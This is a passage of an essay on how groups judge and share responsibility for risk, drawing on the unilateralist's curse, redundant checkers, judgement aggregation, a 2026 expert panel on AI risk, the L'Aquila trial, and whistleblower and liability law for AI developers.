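Bostrom and his co-authors suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence before acting, although sharing evidence about a dangerous discovery may itself cause harm. They can also require a higher estimate before they act. Someone about to act alone should consider why everyone else with the same opportunity has held back. In one version of the model, where the values of possible projects also vary with a standard deviation of 1, two people do best if each acts only on an estimate above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

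A third remedy is to accept a group decision. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety, and a conference at Asilomar in California set guidelines the next year. This did not settle the matter for the residents of Cambridge, who had taken no part. Bostrom and colleagues recognise that a vote among those able to carry out a project leaves out everyone else it affects. It also leaves out people who could have acquired the ability but thought the project too harmful to pursue. A vote among the leading AI developers would have this second bias, because it would exclude anyone who considered their models too dangerous to build.

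One objection is that some people who acted alone did a great deal of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors doubt whether history supports their own advice. Bostrom's group replies that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures may have discouraged independent action too much. The second point is convincing for leaks, since a person in Ellsberg's position risks going to prison and losing their career. It also suggests that the advice suits AI developers better than leakers, because investors and competitors push developers towards release.

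The same mathematics applies in reverse when any member can block a project, as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block a resolution. The most pessimistic member then decides, and the group will reject too many good projects, such as the 14 per cent of safe models stopped by a single objection.

### Extra checkers and careless ones

The discussion so far has assumed that each checker is equally careful no matter how many others there are. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons.

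Adding backups can make a system less safe in three ways. First, an extra component can bring down the whole system. A second aircraft engine is useful if the first one stops, but it can also catch fire, and an extra guard might be working for the terrorists. The second is "social shirking", in which people do less because they expect others to do the job. The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they believe they have a backup. NASA's managers did something similar when they cited the shuttle's second O-ring as a reason to keep flying.

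In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everybody's effectiveness. Two guards are then 60 per cent effective each, and at least one of them succeeds with probability

1 − 0.4² = 0.84

Five guards succeed only 56 per cent of the time, and six are useless. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) showed how much these results depend on the assumed effect of each new guard on the others. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level, five guards succeed about 92 per cent of the time, and the success rate declines slowly as more are added. If the reduction is 5 per cent, a handful of guards are almost certain to succeed.

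Bunn pointed out that no public data showed which curve was right. He also suggested that each guard might perform better in a larger force, because a larger force can make people work in pairs, which protects against a traitor, and because guards who expect to win are less likely to run away. He proposed measuring the effect of guard numbers in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already hold.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) later simulated a security force that grows whenever the public feels unsafe. Infiltrators made security decline as the force grew, and shirking made the decline worse, but overcompensation alone did not reverse the gains. Because the simulation used Sagan's hypotheses, it shows that infiltration and shirking could do this kind of damage, but not how often real guards behave this way.

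The design writer Don Norman applies the argument to people who check technical work. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) discusses NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in the reviews, and Norman suspects that having so many was part of the cause. This is plausible, but a hundred careful people could also have missed the fault if they had all relied on the same faulty information. If reviewers were shirking, NASA needed fewer of them, each clearly responsible for something, whereas a shared error called for someone to check the switches in a different way.

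An AI developer could discourage shirking by having each evaluator sign for a particular question, so that none could assume someone else had answered it. But this could leave nobody examining the whole system, as happened with MCAS.

### Majorities that contradict themselves

Dividing a decision into questions creates another difficulty, even if every reviewer is careful. Suppose three reviewers agree that a model is too dangerous to release if, and only if, it can give serious help with a biological weapon and its safeguards would fail against a determined attacker. They answer as follows:

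| | Can it help? | Would the safeguards fail? | Too dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer B | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If each reviewer decided each premise by tossing a coin, this would happen about 9 per cent of the time.

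In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), List and Pettit give an example in which employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. With three employees, a majority can accept each of these points while all three vote against buying the guard, because each rejects a different point. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges.

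Changing the voting rule cannot remove the problem entirely. List and Pettit prove that no method of combining such judgements guarantees a complete and consistent result if it accepts every consistent set of individual opinions, counts all members equally and treats every question the same way. Groups usually give up the last condition. They can vote on the premises and accept whatever follows, or vote on the conclusion and ignore the premises.

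The choice between voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion affects which errors a group is likely to make. Suppose each of the three reviewers is right 70 per cent of the time on each premise, independently. If both premises are true, the group identifies the danger 61 per cent of the time by voting on the premises (0.784²), but only 49 per cent of the time by voting on the conclusion. If just one premise is true, the model is safe enough to release, and voting on the premises raises a false alarm 17 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for voting on the conclusion. A group that worries more about missing a danger than about delaying a safe release therefore has a reason to vote on the premises. It should choose the procedure before anyone votes, because a chairman who has seen the answers can pick the verdict whenever the two procedures disagree. A company could also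 report truthfully that most reviewers did not consider its model too dangerous, and leave out that most of them expected its safeguards to fail.

### A panel of 272 AI experts

The Delphi method is meant to keep some of the benefits of independence while letting experts learn from one another. Experts give their opinions and reasons anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and can then change their own. Anonymity makes them less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and sharing reasons can clear up misunderstandings. But once experts have seen the group's answers, their own are no longer independent, so agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than the same agreement in the first.

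Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the method with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons, and the experts estimated severity only for the risks they said they knew about. For each of these, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that the risk might cause by 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion, or a comparable disaster such as the global collapse of democracy.

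The experts' mean estimate was a 21.5 per cent chance that dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments added no new safeguards, and a 12 per cent chance with "pragmatic" and cost-effective safeguards. Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had a probability of at least 10 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the chance of at least one catastrophe. It would be 85 per cent or higher if those 18 risks were independent, but the researchers warn against inferring that it is high, because catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

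The figure of 21.5 per cent covers more than disasters that kill a million people. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would also count as catastrophic. Experts may have had different disasters in mind, and they disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were. A mean can hide such disagreement. If 80 people said 5 per cent and 40 said 55 per cent, the mean would be about 22 per cent, although nobody gave that answer.

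The 95 per cent confidence interval, from 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, indicates how much the mean might vary with a different group of similar experts. It does not cover errors that such experts share. Of the 272 experts, 120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. If the correlation between their errors were only 0.1, their average would be about as precise as that of nine independent judges. AI risk is also a small field. The paper's authors, many of whom were on the panel, include Marta Ziosi and Malcolm Murray, who also worked on the studies of AI risk management and of developers' safety policies. Policy makers who read all three should not treat them as entirely separate opinions.

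Some of the shared error probably makes the estimates too high. Some members volunteered through a public form, and people who worry about AI are more likely to volunteer and to have studied its dangers. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the most accurate general forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues report estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030 from forecasting tournaments, but these are hard to compare with the panel's because at least one set a threshold of about 800 million deaths. They say the panel's estimates are within a factor of ten of other forecasts. The true figure could therefore be a few per cent, which would still be alarming.

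Events since 2025 could raise or lower the estimate. The experts answered before Anthropic announced Mythos and before AI models found weaknesses in encryption, but also before California's disclosure law and the European Commission's new powers took effect. They had received no definition of "pragmatic" safeguards, so the fall from 21.5 to 12 per cent is poor evidence of what any particular law would achieve. The rankings are probably more useful than the percentages, because a tendency to exaggerate every risk would affect the rankings less.

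The panel also rated who was exposed to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. For nearly every risk, the typical expert gave developers of general-purpose AI 4 or 5 out of 5 for responsibility, and governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high. The panel rated users and members of the public affected by AI as the most exposed, with typical scores of 4 or 5, but typically gave the affected public only 2 or 3 for responsibility. It rated companies that supply computing power and data among the least exposed.

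Better evidence could settle many disagreements about exposure, but Saeri and colleagues regard disagreements about responsibility as largely normative. The jury theorem therefore offers little support for the panel's second finding. It assumes that there is a correct answer and that each member is more likely than not to find it, but knowing how AI models fail does not obviously make someone a better judge of people's responsibilities to each other. Only nine members said they worked for a frontier AI company and twelve for a government. More than two-thirds of those who named a type of employer were at universities or other research organisations, so the panel was mostly assigning duties to other people.

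## Who answers for a judgement that many people made

Experts on AI risk may agree that developers and governments share responsibility for preventing a disaster, but this does little to tell a bereaved family who failed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands in 1980. He was writing about public officials, who contribute to a policy in so many ways that an outsider may find nobody who independently decided on it. Engineers and their managers often work the same way.

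### A television tower in Texas

*Moral Responsibility in R&D Networks* (Doorn, 2011) describes an accident in 1982. Antenna Engineering had designed an antenna for a Texan television station, and a second firm, Riggers, was hoisting it up the tower in sections. The last section had microwave baskets on its side that got in the way of the lifting cables. Riggers asked for a redesign and then for permission to remove the baskets. Antenna Engineering refused both requests. It had been liable on an earlier job after a crew put the baskets back badly. Riggers therefore made its own extension for the lifting point, without an engineer, and asked Antenna Engineering to check the plan. Antenna Engineering refused again because commenting might make it liable. The bolts in the extension failed and five people died.

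Each firm could claim that it failed one of the usual conditions for blame, which include causal contribution, wrongdoing, knowledge and freedom:

- The bolt manufacturer supplied bolts with half the proper strength. But Riggers had underestimated the stress on them by a factor of seven, so even sound bolts would have held only if Riggers had allowed a safety margin of more than seven. The weak bolts may have made no difference.
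- Antenna Engineering knew about the makeshift hoist, but it broke no law or contract by refusing to help.
- Riggers made the worst mistake, but did not know it, and Antenna Engineering had turned down every safer plan it proposed.

These excuses are not equally good. Ignorance that comes from negligence does not count, and Riggers could have hired an engineer. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* quotes a strict definition of this problem from the 2015 book by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart. The problem occurs when people can reasonably hold a group responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any individual responsible. The tower may not qualify, since Riggers looks negligent. Yet only the bolt manufacturer paid anything, in an out-of-court settlement.

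Antenna Engineering's refusal to look at the plan is the most worrying part of the case. If people can be held liable for giving advice but not for withholding it, a firm that fears blame will avoid finding out whether others are about to make a mistake.

### Emissions that nobody was checking

A gap in responsibility can also arise before anything goes wrong, when nobody is responsible for a necessary task. Doorn's main example is a Dutch project to treat sewage with dense granules of sludge, which sink quickly and so allow a much smaller plant. Engineers were scaling up a three-litre laboratory reactor to a pilot plant 500 times larger, partly on unproven assumptions about the microbiology. Ethicists who followed the project asked who was responsible for "secondary emissions", meaning unwanted substances in the treated water that no regulation yet covered. The technology's users thought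 the research phase should deal with them, while most of the researchers left them to a phase for which they were not responsible. Both groups thought the risk negligible because ordinary sewage plants rely on similar processes, but nobody had checked whether they were right.

Doorn compares three grounds for assigning responsibility in such a case. Assigning it by merit means asking who deserves blame. If the emissions later harmed farmers who relied on the treated water, the team as a whole would have failed to take reasonable care, but probably no single member would meet every condition for blame. The researchers were best placed to fill the gap in knowledge, but the producers and users of the technology would cause the harm. Blaming the whole team would be unfair to people who had done their own work properly.

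A different approach starts from the rights of those affected. On this view, nobody may expose the farmers to a risk without their informed consent, and whoever causes damage must repair it, even if they were not at fault. Everyone in the project agreed that the water boards using the new plants would be legally liable. That settles who pays, but Doorn expects such strict liability to deter water boards from using new technology, and a rule of individual consent gives every neighbour a veto. She also argues that compensation gives engineers little incentive to improve a design. This is her weakest point, because a water board that expects to pay for damage has a good reason to test the water first. She concedes in a footnote that higher insurance premiums might have that effect.

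Someone who assigns responsibility by its consequences asks who can prevent the harm and whether giving them the job will get it done. The ethicists took this approach, and once they had pointed out the gap, the engineering consultancy and the university applied for money to study the emissions. Doorn considers this approach the most useful in engineering, but she warns that people do a job badly if they think it unfair that they have it. She therefore wants the people involved to agree on a fair procedure for dividing up the duties.

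Doorn developed the same proposal in a chapter of the 2015 book. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that it would work, because people with different moral theories may also disagree about what is fair. The sewage project is only mild evidence against that doubt, because it involved a few organisations that all wanted the plant to succeed, and it had ethicists on hand to notice the missing task.

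### Offshore oil and partial control

In *Moral Responsibility, Technology, and Experiences of the Tragic*, Coeckelbergh (2010) argues that offshore engineers seldom meet the conditions of freedom and knowledge that traditional moral theories assume. They act on one another's work, none of them fully controls the technology, and they cannot be sure what will follow. He therefore thinks the search for a culprit often starts from a false picture of their work. The standard response to disasters such as the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed eleven people in the Gulf of Mexico, is, he argues, to place full responsibility on individuals, or on companies as if they were individuals.

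In *Imagination, distributed responsibility and vulnerable technological systems*, Coeckelbergh and Wackers apply a similar idea to Snorre A, a Norwegian platform that had a gas blowout in 2004. They find codes of ethics for individual practitioners too narrow for such a system, and develop a concept of "distributed responsibility" to supplement them. Their remedy is again imagination, which managers and engineers need to see beyond their own disciplines. It could have helped the sewage researchers, since each group thought the emissions belonged to somebody else's stage of the work.

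Partial control is a poor excuse, however. A company that drills in deep water knows it will not have full control, and drills anyway. Coeckelbergh's argument is a better reason to blame people in degrees, according to what they knew and could have changed, than to excuse them all.

### The L'Aquila trial

Italian courts had to decide what each of seven people owed the residents of L'Aquila, a city in the mountains east of Rome. Small earthquakes had been shaking the area since October 2008, and a local technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was predicting a large one from radon measurements. On the morning of 30 March 2009, the regional civil protection office announced that it expected no more shocks. A magnitude 4.1 tremor followed that afternoon.

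*Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) reconstructs the next few days from the trial documents. Guido Bertolaso, the head of the national Civil Protection Department, arranged for leading experts to meet in L'Aquila on 31 March. He said on the telephone that the meeting would be "more of a media move", intended to calm people. The experts talked for an hour and agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that the tremors were unlikely to grow stronger. Franco Barberi, a volcanologist, added that L'Aquila was in an earthquake zone and would have a big earthquake sooner or later.

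The public heard a more comforting message from Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis. Earlier that day he had told a television station that there was no danger, that the tremors were helpfully releasing energy, and that people should drink a glass of Montepulciano rather than worry. Broadcasters used this interview instead of what officials and experts said after the meeting.

The claim about energy was wrong, as a short calculation shows. The energy of an earthquake of magnitude M grows roughly as 10^(1.5M). Bertolaso had spoken on the telephone of a hundred tremors of magnitude 4. Compared with one earthquake of magnitude 6.3, they would release

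100 × 10^(1.5 × (4 − 6.3)) ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 per cent as much energy. An earthquake of magnitude 6.3 struck in the early hours of 6 April and killed 309 people. Some residents who usually left their houses after a tremor had stayed indoors that night, and their relatives blamed the official reassurances.

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six experts with assessing the earthquake risk badly and falsely reassuring the public, and so contributing to 29 of the deaths. They did not accuse anyone of failing to predict the earthquake, as the geophysics magazine Eos points out. The indictment, which the Tribunale di L'Aquila reproduces in its judgment, alleges "negligent cooperation". Under this part of Italian law, people can be held responsible together for harm they carelessly caused together, so the prosecutors did not need to find one person who had done everything.

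In October 2012 the trial judge, Marco Billi, convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. He held that the experts shared the department's duty to take precautions and to inform the public fairly. In his view, they should have considered the city's weak buildings and the people living in them, as well as the tremors, and corrected any misleading information from the department.

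An appeal court acquitted the six experts in November 2014, and Italy's highest court upheld the ruling a year later. The appeal judges divided the duty that Billi had treated as shared. They held that the scientists owed the department advice that was sound by the science of the time, and thought they had given it. They held that the department was responsible for informing the public, and that De Bernardinis had done so negligently. They convicted him over 13 of the 29 deaths and gave him a suspended sentence of two years. They considered the weak buildings irrelevant to the meeting because the experts had known about them for years and had met to interpret the tremors.

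This division is fairer to the scientists, since nobody should go to prison for a remark someone else made on television before the meeting began. In *The l'Aquila trial*, Cocco, Cultrera and colleagues (2015) also maintain that the reassuring message did not come from the experts. Most of these researchers worked for the national geophysics institute, whose president was one of the defendants, but the timing of the interview supports their claim. The evidence against the experts is that Barberi and Mauro Dolce, an engineer, each telephoned Bertolaso that evening to say the meeting had gone "as instructed". They seem to have known that the department wanted more from them than science.

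The appeal court's division of responsibility also leaves gaps, as the sewage project's did. Nobody at the meeting had a duty to ask what a strong earthquake would do to the buildings, or to object when the news contradicted the experts. Imperiale and Vanclay attribute the acquittals to Italian regulations that never defined a proper risk assessment.

The appeal judges saw no reason to think that the tremors had made a major earthquake more likely. Francesco Mulargia, a seismologist at the University of Bologna, called this false in Cartlidge (2015), *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*. He said that 99 in 100 such swarms lead to nothing serious, but that they are still an important warning sign. A 1 in 100 chance hardly justifies evacuating a city for months, but a family might reasonably decide to spend a cold night in the car because of it. De Bernardinis's false reassurance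 made that choice harder for families.

The legal scholar Domenico Notaro questions the conviction of De Bernardinis in a round table on the case, *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2017). He asks how an official could have foreseen an earthquake that the experts could not. The highest court held, in effect, that De Bernardinis could have foreseen people dropping their guard. Notaro thinks this stretches the crime of negligent killing too far. He would rather have the law define what each official and expert must do and penalise a breach of those duties, whether or not anyone dies.

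### When everyone is responsible

The main objection to sharing a risk judgement is that nobody will carry out a duty that belongs to everybody. Lenk (1998), in *Distributability Problems and Challenges to the Future Resolution of Responsibility Conflicts*, retells a story about wine-growers who agree to fill a barrel for their vicar, each giving two litres of his best wine. The vicar's first glass is pure water, because every grower gave water instead. Among a hundred growers, a single cheat would have diluted the wine by 1 per cent, too little for anyone to taste.

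The story supports the objection as a prediction about how people behave. It does not show that sharing a duty reduces anyone's guilt, because every grower broke his own promise. Lenk thinks compensation is easier to divide than moral responsibility. The growers could split the price of another barrel, but it would be odd to say that each was guilty of only a hundredth of the deceit. Lenk also holds that people can delegate a task but not, in general, their moral responsibility for it.

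Where contributors are careless rather than dishonest, the danger is that each leaves a task to someone else. Suppose an assessment involves ten necessary tasks, and each has a 5 per cent chance of falling between two people. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one task goes undone is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

Naming an owner for every task is the obvious remedy and would have dealt with the sewage emissions, but whoever writes the list can forget a task. If a second person checks the list and finds four out of five omissions, each task's chance of going undone falls to 1 per cent, and the chance that at least one of the ten is missed falls to about 10 per cent.

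A duty to check on others must have limits, or people will spend their time watching colleagues and take less care over their own work. It is most useful where one person relies on another. An expert who advises an official could be required to read the public statement based on that advice and object if it is wrong. Billi expected something like this of the L'Aquila experts, but imposing the duty after the event, through a prison sentence, was harsh. Notaro suggests that experts write down their method, the information they used and how disputed the science is. The formal minutes of the L'Aquila meeting are dated 6 April, the day of the earthquake, which was too late to correct anyone. The law would also have to protect honest checkers, or they will refuse to check, as Antenna Engineering did.

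A person who finds a gap and cannot persuade anyone to fill it needs a safe way to tell somebody outside. After the Challenger disaster, according to Lenk, Thiokol moved Roger Boisjoly and Allan McDonald to another department, which both men regarded as a kind of punishment. Such treatment could discourage other engineers from speaking up.

### Whistleblowers at AI companies

Many whistleblower laws protect people who report a breach of the law. They are of limited use to a researcher who believes that releasing a model would be legal but dangerous. California's SB 53 goes further by barring developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but does not have to prove it. That standard would suit someone like Boisjoly,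 who could not put a number on his concern. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on their response.

These protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer in another team who notices a problem may have to rely on more general employment law, and outside evaluators who work in a company's offices depend largely on their contracts. The sewage project suggests that limiting the protections this way is a mistake, because the people who noticed the missing task were outsiders. In the European Union, the general directive on whistleblowers has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it covers contractors as well as staff. But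 whistleblowers who use it must report a breach, which may be hard to identify when the company chooses its own risk limits.

### Legal action against AI developers

Two legal actions in the autumn of 2026 tested whether existing American law could make AI developers answer for their judgements about risk. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios.

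The commission is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices. A case about deception would resemble the one against De Bernardinis, because the company would answer for what it told people, not for how well it had assessed the danger. Judging unfairness is closer to judging acceptable risk. Unfair practices are those likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The commission can therefore act before an injury occurs. But the test concerns injury to consumers, and the victims of an attack may never have used the product.

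On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal reports that they want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. Because they are asking the court to prevent harm, they do not have to show which company's model killed someone. Suing five developers together also weakens the familiar excuse that if one stopped, its competitors would carry on.

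The nonprofits cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Those warnings make it hard for the companies to plead ignorance, but they are weaker evidence that a particular model is dangerous, and a court may hesitate to forbid a whole line of research on that basis. Relying on them could also discourage executives from speaking openly, since one who has never mentioned the danger is harder to sue. Developers have a similar incentive to avoid testing, because looking hard for dangerous abilities creates records that opponents can use, while a developer that hardly looks can say it did not know. A legal duty to test, with a penalty for failing to, would reduce that incentive.

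Suppose a company's testers try ten times to get help with a biological weapon from a model, fail, and report that the model is safe. After the release, a more patient attacker succeeds, and he is the person most to blame. The testers can say they followed the company's procedure, and the executives can say they trusted the testers. Outside evaluators saw only what the company let them see and could not stop the release. If government specialists also examined the model in secret, the victims' families might never find out that they had.

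The law might not fill this gap. California can fine a developer for breaking its own published safety framework, but a developer that followed a weak framework would not have broken it. Families could sue for negligence, but they would have to show that the model's answers made a difference to the attack, much as the judges in L'Aquila looked for a link between an official's words and each death. Under strict liability, families would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove that the answers made a difference. The damage from a mass-casualty attack might also exceed what the developer could pay.

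Under Doorn's third approach, the company would settle part of the question of who answers before the release. It could name the person who decides that ten attempts are enough and assign someone else to challenge that decision. Both would know beforehand that they might have to explain themselves, and the families would know whom to ask.
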